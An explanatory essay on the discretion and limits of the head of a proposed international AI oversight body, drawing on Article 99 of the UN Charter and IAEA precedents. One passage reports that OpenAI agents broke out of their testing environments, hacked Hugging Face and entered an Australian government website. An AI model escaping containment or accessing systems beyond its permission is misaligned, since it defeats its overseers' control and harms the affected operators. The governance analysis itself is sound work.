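# How much discretion the head of an international AI oversight body should have, and what should limit it

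## What the head of an international body does, and why the question arises for AI

States create international organisations, usually by treaty, to carry out common tasks such as checking that nuclear material stays in civilian use or tracking the spread of disease. Most have a single executive head, called a director-general or secretary-general, who runs the staff and speaks for the organisation in public. How much the head may do without first asking the member states varies widely among organisations. Some heads may only pass on facts, while others may declare an emergency or open an inquiry that a government would rather avoid.

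No international body yet has its own inspectors to oversee the most advanced AI systems. During 2026 heads of government and UN officials asked for a body of roughly this kind. Its head might be the first person outside a company or a national government to learn that an AI system had become dangerous. If the head had to wait for member states to agree before saying anything, the warning could come too late. But a head who could act without limits might halt lawful work on weak evidence, or as a favour to a friendly government. The founders would therefore have to decide how much discretion the head should have, meaning the freedom to choose whether, when and how to act without first asking member states.

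### How a treaty organisation works

The member states negotiate the treaty, fund the organisation and can amend the rules or leave. A hundred or more governments cannot jointly manage daily work, so in most large organisations they meet in full once a year or less often and leave supervision to a smaller board or council. That board or council is the governing body, though in some organisations the full assembly fills this role. The secretariat is the permanent staff of inspectors, scientists, lawyers and administrators. The executive head leads the secretariat and answers to the governing body.

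A delegate on the board represents a government, votes as it instructs and loses the post when it decides. The secretariat's staff are international civil servants who work for the organisation, though they may share a delegate's nationality and training. Article 100 of the UN Charter, which many later treaties copied, forbids the Secretary-General and the staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, and obliges governments not to try to influence them. In practice the separation is never complete. Governments choose the head, lobby for senior posts for their own nationals and can pay their dues late, and a head who wants a second term needs their votes.

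### Six powers, from reporting to acting

Suppose a treaty requires states to declare every AI training run above a certain size, and the organisation's analysts notice a data centre drawing far more electricity than its declared work needs. Depending on the treaty, the head could respond in six ways, listed here from weakest to strongest.

The head can *report* the discrepancy by including it in the organisation's regular account of its work, which members may not read promptly. The head can *alert* the governing body by formally presenting the matter as a danger, outside the routine reports. The UN Secretary-General has a similar right under Article 99 of the Charter. An alert doesn't order anyone to act, but after it no member can claim not to have known. The head can also *convene* members by having a meeting called on the subject. This form of agenda-setting power matters because a board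 whose largest members would prefer not to discuss a danger can leave a written alert unanswered for months.

The power to *investigate* lets the head question the government, collect evidence and, where the treaty allows, send inspectors to the data centre. A *formal finding* is an official determination that has consequences under the rules. The head might determine that the run broke the duty to declare, and the treaty might then oblige other members to stop selling chips to the operator. The strongest power is the *provisional measure*, a decision that takes effect at once and lapses unless the governing body confirms it. For example, the head could order the run to stop for fourteen days while the governing body met.

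At some point in this sequence, the head moves from raising a concern to directing a state. A report, an alert or a meeting may embarrass a government but leaves its legal duties unchanged, while an order to stop the run directs it. Investigation can fall into either category. Studying satellite images and company filings needs nobody's consent, but an inspection obliges a government to admit inspectors. A formal finding contains no order, but it has the same effect as one if the treaty ties a penalty to it, or if insurers and other governments treat it as a signal to pull out. A rough test is whether the head's act requires a government to do something it was previously free not to do. If it doesn't, leaving the decision to one person is much easier to justify.

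The test measures only an act's legal force, but an act can also do harm in other ways. A leaked alert could wipe out much of a company's value, or persuade a rival state that it had fallen behind and must hurry. So even the mild powers need some limits, though probably fewer than a power to give orders.

### Why states delegate, and how they keep control

Political scientists describe the relation between states and a secretariat as delegation from a principal to an agent. States delegate a task because they expect to gain expertise, speed and neutrality. Few governments could afford their own staff of specialists in testing AI models, and a shared staff spreads the cost. One official can decide in an afternoon what a board of several dozen governments would debate for weeks. And if the United States accuses a Chinese laboratory, or China accuses an American one, the other government will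 see the accusation as an attempt to gain an advantage. It is more likely to consider the same accusation from an official whom both governments helped to choose.

The danger is that the agent pursues other aims. A head may want a larger budget, reappointment, a place in history or the approval of a home government, or may hold strong views about AI that most members do not share. Tighter control reduces this danger, but it also weakens the neutrality that made delegation worthwhile, because no one else will see a head as neutral if a few powerful members can steer their decisions.

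States have refused to delegate for that reason. The Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the UN in 1946, would have given an international organisation control of fissionable raw materials and a monopoly of all dangerous nuclear activities. According to one explanation reported in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, the plan failed because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. Emerging Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics also eroded support, so nobody can say how far a more even-handed plan would have got.

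Even an honest head may differ from the members over how much evidence justifies an alarm. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *L* the loss if it is real and nobody acts, and *C* the cost of a false alarm, and assume that an alarm averts the loss. Raising the alarm is then worthwhile when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If a missed danger would harm the members nine times as much as a false alarm, they should want to hear about any danger with a probability above 10 per cent. But a head who expects a false alarm to end their career, and the blame for a missed danger to be shared by everyone, may weigh the two equally and keep quiet until the probability reaches 50 per cent. A head who enjoys attention will warn too readily. Rules on evidence, reappointment and removal matter partly because they change how probable a danger must be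 before the head speaks up.

States can constrain the head before, during or after an act. Beforehand, they can write the mandate, choose the person and set a standard of evidence, and they may also require the head to consult an expert committee. These controls take little time in a crisis, but their drafters have to guess what the crisis will look like. During an act, a board or a panel of judges can stop it, shorten it or let it lapse. This fits the control to the case but slows the response. Afterwards, states can order a review, cut the budget, refuse a second term or recall the head, which means removing them before the term ends. A head constrained only afterwards can act fast, but these controls come too late for a laboratory that has already lost a month's work to a false alarm.

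Control during the act depends largely on whether the board must vote to allow the act (an *approval rule*) or to stop it (a *blocking rule*). Suppose a board of thirty states decides by two-thirds, or twenty votes. Eleven states can defeat the head's proposal under an approval rule by withholding their votes, but under a blocking rule the same eleven can protect it, because the other nineteen are one vote short of stopping it. Absence and delay have the same effect as withheld votes, so if the board cannot agree even to meet, the act cannot go ahead under an approval rule but stays in force under a blocking rule. Two treaties could therefore give the head the same power in the same words but very different freedom to use it.

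Five questions bring out these limits in any organisation, whatever its field:

1. Who appoints the head?
2. What evidence does the head need before acting?
3. Who can stop the act, and by what vote?
4. How long does the act last?
5. Who can remove the head?

The answers depend on one another. A blocking rule gives the head little freedom if one large contributor can get them dismissed, and a loose standard of evidence is easier to accept if the head's action expires in two weeks.

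### The calls for an AI body in 2026

These questions were mostly theoretical for AI until the autumn of 2026. At the UN General Assembly that September, 128 of 194 national statements mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The immediate cause was a run of incidents. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June, as The Indian Express reported in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. His disclosure came three months after the breach, and no international official was responsible for making such disclosures happen sooner.

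The most specific proposal came from Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. Their appeal of 21 September, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model and governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also urges UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The 22 initial signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France. As the Hindustan Times pointed out in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the appeal is not binding, creates no agency and names no thresholds.

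It does not mention a head either, though its last clause can hardly work without one. States can only meet "when" a model crosses a threshold if somebody has measured the model and declared that it did. A declaration that triggers a meeting is in effect a formal finding, which makes convening a greater power than it sounds. If the member states keep that decision for themselves, the government whose company built the model will have a strong reason to dispute the measurement. If an official makes the decision, all five questions arise.

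Anews reported that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities. Many critics of the comparison point out that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, that private companies do much of the development, that the systems are digital and hard to detect, and that experts disagree about the risks. Hatz accepts these differences but still defends the use of nuclear precedents, because we can also learn from a policy that worked for reactors but would fail for AI. That seems right for the study of executive heads. However, nuclear inspectors can weigh and sample material, while the head of an AI body would more often have to act on test scores and inferences about software, which a government could contest more easily. The second question may therefore be harder to answer for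 AI than it was for uranium.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, objected to the whole approach in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Spielkamp argued that negotiating a worldwide agreement would take years, while the companies carried on undisturbed, and that the EU and the United States could already enforce existing law and hold developers liable. The delay is a strong argument against waiting for a treaty but a weaker one against the institution itself, because prosecutors in Brussels or Washington can enforce existing law while diplomats negotiate.

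António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the appeal on the day it came out, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, he asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", backed by "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The framework would include common safety measures, coordinated testing, transparency requirements and independent evaluation of frontier models, according to UA.News (*Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*).

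The appeal asks for less than it may seem to. The summit did not aim at a treaty or binding rules (Mediafax, *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*), and at its close Guterres asked states only to "begin discussions" (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). The word "independent" is also ambiguous, because evaluators can be independent of AI companies and still take instructions from governments. Independence from governments is a far larger concession, and the appeal does not settle whether states should make it. Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, so the deadline falls in his successor's term. Twelve days before the Bridgetown appeal, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, called the choice of that successor critical because Guterres was leaving at an important moment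 for global AI governance.

The largest obstacle is the United States. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that "we totally reject global governance of AI". Several of the reasons he gave in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) are complaints about delegation. He argued that centralised bureaucracies would slow the adoption of AI, as fear had held back nuclear power for decades, and that a focus on speculative risks would entrench established companies and shut out developing countries. He also said that rules should be local because the needs they serve are local, and that powers governments create in the name of safety could become instruments of "tyrannical control". Kratsios repeated the rejection at the Security Council on 23 September,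 this time against a "global regulator", as MeriTalk reported in *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*.

The United States has been less absolute in practice than in its language. It signed the declaration from the New Delhi summit (Brookings, *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*). In September it also proposed to China that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that bear on national security (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech*). Washington is therefore willing to exchange warnings with a rival government, but it refuses to accept an authority above governments. That refusal matters most for formal findings and provisional measures.

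China, by contrast, does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), and it has backed a new AI organisation in Shanghai. At the Security Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer cross-border cooperation and accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" (dpa-AFX, *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). None of this amounts to consent to inspections.

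Some company executives have asked for more than Washington will grant. Before the same Council, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for fast and accurate incident reporting, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Their cooperation could matter a good deal to the head of a future body. The head could issue a report or an alert about an American laboratory without American consent, but would need information that is mostly held by companies under American law.

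## The UN Secretary-General's right to warn the Security Council

The best-known alert power is in Article 99 of the UN Charter, under which the Secretary-General "may bring to the attention of the Security Council any matter which ...". The Council is the UN's fifteen-member body for questions of war and peace. Its five permanent members, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, can each veto a decision. By the usual count, Secretaries-General have formally used Article 99 only four times since 1945.

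The founding treaty of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, gave the League's head no such right. *The Origins and Development of Article 99 of the Charter* (Schwebel, 1994) points out that in a war or a threat of war he had to summon the League's Council, but only when a member asked. Viscount Cranborne, speaking for Britain in 1943, thought this was why the League's warnings had come late. He argued that a small country finds it embarrassing to accuse a neighbour with which it is officially friendly, so it waits until it is too late to avert the war, and that an international official would not have that difficulty (quoted in Dorn, 2004, *Early and Late Warning by the UN Secretary-General of Threats to Peace*).

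The commission that prepared the UN's first sessions described the new right as greater than any power the head of an international organisation had held before. Schwebel considers this slightly exaggerated, because early resolutions of the League's Assembly had given its head something very similar. But member states never wrote that role into the League's treaty, and it came to nothing. Eric Drummond, the League's first Secretary-General, later said he wished he had had Article 99.

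### The wording of Article 99

The word "may" makes the warning optional. No government can order a Secretary-General to give one, and no court or committee reviews a decision to keep quiet. Some Secretaries-General have spoken as if they had a duty to warn. Dag Hammarskjöld, who held the office from 1953 to 1961, referred to his "obligations" under the article when French and Tunisian troops were fighting in 1961. If the drafters had written "shall", the Secretary-General would have lost discretion over timing but gained some protection, since an official who must warn can tell an angry government that the treaty left no choice.

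The phrase "any matter" in Article 99 is broader than the "dispute" or "situation" that states can bring to the Council under other articles. It isn't limited to military matters, so a Secretary-General could already use the article for an AI incident that seemed likely to endanger peace between states. UN officials have traditionally read the article more narrowly. According to Dorn, in UN usage, bringing a matter to the Council's attention means placing a new item on its agenda, which would rule out a warning about a war the Council is already discussing. Secretaries-General have not kept to this reading.

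The words "in his opinion" in Article 99 let the Secretary-General decide how much evidence is enough. He needs no proof and no expert committee's agreement, and although members can disagree with his opinion, they cannot declare the warning invalid. Hammarskjöld inferred from these words "a broad discretion to conduct inquiries", since an opinion needs a factual basis. Javier Pérez de Cuéllar later relied on Article 99 to investigate Iraq's use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war, because the General Assembly resolution he could have cited had divided the members. The right to warn grew into a right to investigate without any change to the Charter, but UN staff still need a government's consent to enter its territory and work there.

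Article 99 of the UN Charter lets the Secretary-General raise any matter that "may threaten" international peace, so a possible danger is enough. A Secretary-General who judges that failing to warn of a war would be far worse than a false alarm can therefore speak while war is still unlikely. In practice, most have waited until they could write that a crisis "poses a serious threat", by which time it was already widely reported. The requirement that the threat be to *international* peace is a firmer limit. To raise a massacre inside one country, a Secretary-General has to make the case that its effects could cross a border.

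### From a warning to a meeting

Under Rule 3 of the Security Council's rules of procedure, which the Council first adopted in January 1946, its president "shall call a meeting" if the Secretary-General brings it a matter under Article 99. Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws, whose handbook covers the Council's procedure, have changed their minds about whether the Council must meet. In *Writing to the Council about Myanmar, Secretary-General Guterres acts under Article 99* (2017), they held that it had no legal obligation to do so. They cited a letter Kurt Waldheim sent in March 1976 about the civil war in Lebanon, which they believed had explicitly invoked the article and which the Council had ignored. In *As Secretary-General candidates are encouraged to act under Article 99* (2026), they say that Waldheim did not cite the article and that Rule 3 does oblige the Council to meet. The plain wording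 of the rule supports their later view.

Waldheim may have avoided citing Article 99 on purpose. The New York Times suggested at the time that he knew Arab governments opposed any "internationalizing" of the Lebanese war, and that citing the article would have forced a formal meeting. The Council held no formal meeting on Lebanon for the rest of that year. A Secretary-General can thus choose between a warning that compels a meeting and a softer one that members can ignore.

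Rule 3 does not help the Council reach a decision. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no vote against from a permanent member, so seven members can block it by withholding their votes, and any one of the five permanent members can veto it.

Invoking Article 99 can make a decision harder to reach. In September 1959 Laos accused Vietnam of aggression and asked for a UN force. The United States wanted the Council to set up a fact-finding committee as a procedural matter, to which the veto does not apply. Hammarskjöld had the Council convened but told it that he was not invoking Article 99 and that he knew too little to judge the facts. Dorn explains that invoking the article would have made the question substantive and exposed the committee to a Soviet veto. The Council created the committee over Soviet objections, and its members later reported that Laos had overstated its case,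 so Hammarskjöld had got an investigation without staking his office on a weak claim.

### Congo, Iran, Lebanon and Gaza

The Congo became independent of Belgium on 30 June 1960 and fell into disorder within days. Belgium sent in troops, the province of Katanga declared secession, and the Congolese government cabled Hammarskjöld for military help. On 13 July he asked the Council to meet that evening. He recommended a UN force, and the Council authorised one before morning by eight votes to none, with China, France and Britain abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Questions Relating to the Situation in the Republic of the Congo (Leopoldville)*. About 3,500 UN troops had arrived a week later, and more than 11,000 by the end of the month.

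Hammarskjöld could move this fast because he had prepared. He had toured Africa in January and seen how unready the Congo was. He had then sent a senior aide, Ralph Bunche, to the independence ceremonies with a deliberately vague mandate to stay and report. But the fast response did not settle the crisis. The force had no authority to fight its way into Katanga, and in early 1961 opponents killed Patrice Lumumba, the first elected prime minister. That February the Council allowed the use of force as a last resort to prevent civil war, according to the United Nations yearbook for 1961.

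Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979 and took its staff hostage. Waldheim waited three weeks, until 25 November, to ask the Council to convene urgently and seek a peaceful solution. On 4 December the Council unanimously called on Iran to release the hostages. Waldheim flew to Tehran at the end of the month with a four-point proposal, which the Iranians rejected. They held the hostages for 444 days and released them only after the Algiers Accords of 1981.

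Pérez de Cuéllar asked for an urgent meeting on 15 August 1989, when shelling in and around Beirut was heavier than at any earlier point in fourteen years of war. The Council met the same day and called for a "total and immediate cease-fire", but the war continued into 1990. The Council made its call in a statement by its president, which carries less legal weight than a resolution. JURIST's *Article 99 of the UN Charter*, relying on The New York Times, reports that Pérez de Cuéllar, the United States, France and Britain had all wanted a resolution. Algeria reportedly blocked it to avoid implying criticism of the Arab League, which had given up its own mediation.

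António Guterres's letter of 6 December 2023 on Gaza is the only one of the four that cites Article 99 by number. The Council had already voted on seven draft resolutions about the war and adopted one. Guterres urged members to prevent a humanitarian catastrophe and repeated his call for a ceasefire. The United Arab Emirates had been working on a ceasefire draft but circulated it only after his letter arrived. Two days later thirteen members voted for the draft, Britain abstained and the United States vetoed it. The Council first demanded a ceasefire in March 2024, for the month of Ramadan, when the United States abstained.

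JURIST counts three successes and one failure, because the Council acted on the first three warnings. This count overstates Article 99's influence. No permanent member opposed the outcome over the Congo, Iran or Lebanon, and three of them wanted a stronger text on Lebanon. One permanent member did object over Gaza, and the warning did not persuade it. Article 99 can make the Council meet sooner and can prompt a member to propose a text, but nothing in these cases suggests that it has ever changed a great power's position.

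### Why the counts differ

No single test produces the conventional list of four. Dorn's definition requires a new matter, which would exclude Gaza because the Council had been discussing it for two months. Requiring the Secretary-General to cite the article by number, in a letter or before the Council, would keep Gaza and the Congo, add Tunisia in 1961, and exclude Iran and Lebanon. The letters on Iran and Lebanon mention only the Secretary-General's "responsibility under the Charter".

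Looser tests give much higher totals. Dorn finds over a dozen implied uses, and Sievers and Daws report published counts that range from four to more than a hundred. Their own list depends on details such as whether the Secretary-General borrowed the article's wording, asked for a meeting, wrote or spoke, and acted alone or alongside a member state. Secretaries-General have not reliably reported their own uses of the article. Trygve Lie, the first to hold the post, claimed to have invoked it over Korea in June 1950, although the United States had called that meeting and he only spoke at it. Pérez de Cuéllar described the Lebanon letter in 1989 as his first use, then wrote in his memoirs that there had been two others.

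The letter on Myanmar is an example of an implied use. In late August 2017 the country's army responded to attacks on security posts with violence that eventually drove more than 745,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. The Council discussed the crisis in private on 30 August, without result. On 2 September Guterres wrote to its president, citing his "responsibility to engage in preventing the outbreak or escalation of conflict" and warning of consequences beyond Myanmar's borders. Sievers and Daws at first took this for a carefully worded use of Article 99. But when a reporter asked Guterres about it, he replied, "I didn't invoke formally Article 99." He said people attached too much importance to formalities and that the substance was clear.

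The softer method had some success. The Council held its first public briefing on Myanmar since 2009 and agreed a presidential statement in November, according to Security Council Report's *Article 99 and Providing the Security Council with Early Warning*. It remained divided on anything stronger. Explicitly invoking Article 99 would have guaranteed the meeting but would not have resolved that disagreement.

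### Why Secretaries-General seldom use the power

One explanation is that the power works because its holders keep it in reserve. Hammarskjöld made this argument in 1958, after the UN had stationed a representative in Jordan to watch a tense situation. The representative's reports would stay private unless the findings were serious, in which case they might amount to a threat under Article 99. The United Nations' *Article 99*, an official digest of practice, quotes Hammarskjöld as writing that the possibility of acting on such findings "lends added weight" to the arrangement. Guterres's spokesman spoke in a similar spirit when he called the Gaza letter a "dramatic constitutional move", a description that would not fit if Secretaries-General sent such letters every month.

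Dorn offers a less flattering explanation. The great powers can alert the Council themselves, so when they haven't raised a crisis, it is usually because they don't want it raised. A Secretary-General who forces it onto the agenda angers them and probably gets nothing in return. U Thant, Secretary-General from 1961 to 1971, said that nothing could be "more divisive or useless" than invoking the article when the Council had no real chance of agreeing on a useful role.

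If Secretaries-General had been saving the power for the worst dangers, they would have used it on those dangers, and they did not. On the whole, formal use has followed what the great powers would tolerate more closely than the scale of the danger. Thant foresaw in July 1971 that the fighting in East Pakistan could set off a war across the subcontinent. But India had Soviet support and Pakistan had American support, and both called the matter internal. Thant sent the Council a confidential memorandum, which its members ignored, and then published it. The Council did not hold an emergency meeting until the war began in December. During the war in Sri Lanka, the Secretary-General briefed the Council only once, and informally. An internal UN review later recommended "more regular and explicit use" of Article 99. By contrast, when Waldheim used the power over the Tehran hostages, the Council's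 president had already called for their release.

Fear does not fully explain this reluctance. Thant objected mainly that a warning would be useless, and a brave official can reach the same conclusion. Kofi Annan said that he had never found it necessary to use the article, and his spokesman explained in 2002 that a phone call to the Council's president now served the same purpose as a formal letter. The right to warn is also of little use if the evidence never reaches the Secretary-General. In Rwanda, UN peacekeepers learned from a militia leader in early 1994 of a plan to slaughter the Tutsi minority. Officials in New York did not act on the warning, and more than half a million people died in about a hundred days.

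Dorn would make warnings routine, so that no government could treat any one of them as an affront. The Council tried something close to this. In November 2010 Britain, then its president, invited the UN's head of political affairs to brief members on whatever worried the Secretariat, whether or not it was on the agenda. The briefings took place monthly for fourteen months, except when the United States held the presidency. They then became rarer as some Council members and some of the countries under discussion objected, and they stopped after December 2013. A year later the Council passed a resolution encouraging the Secretary-General to use Article 99. Members evidently support early warning in general but dislike it when it concerns particular countries. The briefings depended on each month's president, so a treaty meant to make such briefings last would have to schedule them.

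The Secretary-General's greatest weakness is that the great powers nearly always know as much about a brewing war as the UN does. Lie learned of the invasion of South Korea in a midnight call from an American official. Dorn concludes that a Secretary-General has a special claim on the Council's attention only when holding information that the major powers lack. The head of an AI body might not share this weakness, because a body that tested models itself could often have such information. Its head would then bring governments facts as well as an opinion.

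### Appointment by veto

The UN Charter both protects and limits the Secretary-General's independence. Article 100 bans instructions from governments but sets no penalty for a government that tries to interfere. Under Article 97, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General, but only "upon the recommendation of the Security Council", which any permanent member can veto. The Charter has no procedure for removing a Secretary-General early, so the permanent members' main leverage over the office is their power to refuse a first or second term.

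The Soviet Union used its veto against the first Secretary-General, Trygve Lie. In June 1950, after North Korea, a Soviet ally, invaded South Korea, Lie told the Council that it had a clear duty to restore peace. When his term was running out later that year, the Soviet Union vetoed his reappointment and the United States threatened to veto anyone else (IANS, *UN may need contingency plan if Security Council deadlock on next Secretary-General*, 2026). The General Assembly extended his term by three years without a recommendation from the Council. The Soviet government then refused to deal with him, and he resigned in 1952.

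Hammarskjöld's conflict with the Soviet Union grew out of the UN operation in the Congo. In early August 1960 the Soviet representative was still praising his efforts, while criticising the UN Command for keeping its troops out of Katanga. By late September Nikita Khrushchev was asking the General Assembly to replace the Secretary-General with a committee of three, representing the Western, communist and neutral states. Hammarskjöld refused to resign, and the plan failed. In a lecture the following year he argued that Article 99, more than any other, had given the office "an explicit political responsibility". He accepted that its holder would have to take positions that some governments disliked, but thought an official could do so impartially by reasoning from the Charter instead of from any country's interests.

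Moscow objected less to the warnings than to Lie's support for the American-led war effort and the way Hammarskjöld ran an operation that the Council had assigned to him. This is a reason for a new organisation to have other officials carry out the response, so that the head who raised the alarm is less likely to become a party to the conflict.

The selection of Guterres's successor shows how the veto affects the choice of a Secretary-General. In secret straw polls, each Council member marks every candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". In later rounds the permanent members use red ballots, which show how many of them object but not which ones. By 30 November 2026 the Council had held ten polls, equalling the 1996 record, and at least one permanent member opposed each of the eight remaining candidates, according to Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres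 successor*. The July figures below come from ETV Bharat's *Costa Rica's Rebeca Grynspan Emerges Frontrunner In First Informal UNSC Poll* (2026) and the November ones from ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

| Candidate | First poll, 30 July | Tenth poll, 30 November | Permanent members against in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 10 for, 1 against | 11 for, 4 against | 2 |
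| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | not yet a candidate | 8 for, 5 against | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett (Guyana) | 9 for, 2 against | 8 for, 5 against | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 for, 2 against | 7 for, 8 against | 3 |

Grynspan has more than the nine votes she needs but still cannot win. Grossi, who runs the International Atomic Energy Agency and its nuclear inspections, had as many supporters in November as in July, but his opponents had risen from two to eight. Because the ballots are secret, nobody outside the Council can say whether his inspection work lost him votes. Even the possibility is awkward, since he has had to keep reporting on nuclear programmes while asking governments with a stake in those reports to back him for a higher post. The founders of an AI body could avoid this by barring its head from seeking another international post for some years.

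Secrecy also means the permanent members need not give reasons, so the safest course for a candidate is to offend none of them. In public hearings in April and June, states asked each of the six candidates then standing how they might be more active in the job, including through Article 99. Promising to use it freely would have meant promising to embarrass the governments that hold the veto. Ivonne Baki, one of the trailing candidates, has proposed a single five-year term so that the holder need not worry about re-election, but candidates would still face the pressure of the first selection.

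After the tenth poll Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, said that without consensus the Council would have to look at "some type of caretaker". Some diplomats expect that an under-secretary-general would fill the gap, and Guterres has said that he will not stay on. The nearest precedent is from November 1961, after Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash, when the Council recommended Thant only as acting Secretary-General because France would not accept him for a full term. An acting head who hopes for the permanent post has a reason to keep quiet. Thant did not seem timid, though, and appealed to Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 while still only acting Secretary-General.

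On 5 December, with no successor chosen, Guterres called the Council "paralysed" and said the next Secretary-General must be independent of powerful nations, as Eurasia Review's *‘Paralysed’ Security Council Stalls UN Chief Election* reported. Lewis Brown of Liberia, the Council's president for the month, had given no date for another poll, according to allAfrica's *Liberia Seeks Breakthrough On Next UN Secretary General*. If the deadlock lasts into January, five newly elected Council members will take part in the choice, but the same five governments will hold the veto.

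## The head of the nuclear agency: passing a suspicion to the Board

The Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has information that governments do not already have. The UN Secretary-General usually has no such information. The agency's inspectors count, weigh and sample nuclear material to check that no state is turning it into weapons. The agency carries out these checks, called safeguards, under an agreement with each state. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires such an agreement from nearly every state without nuclear weapons.

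The Director General reports the inspectors' suspicions to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, and he has some choice over when to report them and how to word them. He cannot declare a state in breach or order it to stop anything.

### The chain of reports in the Statute

Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty of 1956, lays down who must tell whom about a breach.

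| Step | Wording | What the Director General can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General | "shall report" | How long his staff go on treating a discrepancy as an open question |
| The Director General passes the report to the Board | "shall thereupon transmit" | The wording of his own account, but not whether to send the report |
| The Board decides whether non-compliance occurred and calls for a remedy | "shall call upon" | Nothing |
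| The Board reports it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly | "shall report" | Nothing |
| The Board cuts off nuclear assistance if the state does not comply | "may" | Nothing |

"Thereupon" means that the head may not delay a report of non-compliance, which gives him some protection against an angry government. But the duty begins only when somebody on his staff calls a discrepancy non-compliance, and the Statute does not define the term. States make many honest mistakes in their nuclear accounts, and inspectors clear up most of them by asking. The inspectors work for the Director General, and according to *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* their reports reach him through his deputy for safeguards. Mohamed ElBaradei, who ran the agency from 1997 to 2009, showed how much discretion this leaves the head. In November 2003 he reported that Iran had for many years hidden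 work on enriching uranium and separating plutonium, the two ways to make material for a bomb. He described breaches of Iran's obligations but avoided the word "non-compliance", and the Board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005.

The Director General has less power than the Secretary-General to force a discussion. Under the Statute, the Board meets "at such times as it may determine", and he can convene a special session of the full membership only when the Board or a majority of members ask for one. He can, however, report directly to the Security Council. Article III requires "the Agency" to notify the Council of questions within its competence, but doesn't specify which official or body must do so. Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, reported Israel's attack on Iran to the Board and the Council on the day it began, 13 June 2025, according to the IAEA's *NPT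 Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

The Board decides most questions by a simple majority of the members present and voting. Abstentions do not count, and no member has a veto. This rule is far easier to satisfy than the Security Council's.

The Board also appoints the Director General for four years, with the approval of the full membership. The Statute sets no limit on further terms and contains no procedure for dismissing him. It places him "under the authority of and subject to the control of the Board" and forbids him to take instructions from any source "external to the Agency". Because the Board is part of the agency, a majority of its governments can give him orders that none could give alone, such as to produce a report he would rather delay.

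### North Korea in 1993

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only in April 1992. The next month it declared a nearly finished plant at its Nyongbyon nuclear centre for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. It told the agency that it had separated a small quantity there once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods. Hans Blix, then Director General, gave the Security Council a step-by-step account of what followed, which the IAEA (1993) published.

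Separating plutonium leaves radioactive waste, and if the plutonium and the waste come from the same fuel, their isotopes should match. Inspectors sampled both and found a mismatch, which suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown them. Blix compared the samples to two gloves that don't match. The analyses also suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times rather than once, but they could not show whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms.

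The missing waste was easier to look for than the missing plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix estimated that each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. The United States, which he called a third party, supplied satellite photographs of two sites at Nyongbyon that might hold the waste. Two agency officials had visited one of them in September 1992 and seen a one-storey building with military equipment inside. Photographs taken during its construction showed a lower storey that landscaping had since hidden. The other site had the layout of a waste store, and photographs from that autumn showed that it had been covered with earth, its road was gone and trees had been planted.

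Blix first asked for samples from both sites informally, in a meeting that began on 30 November, because he thought North Korea would accept an invited visit more readily. On 9 February 1993 he formally requested a special inspection. The agency may request one when a state hasn't given it enough information to do its work, and the request can cover places the state never declared. The Director General can make the request without a vote of the Board. The agency had never used the procedure for an undeclared site before.

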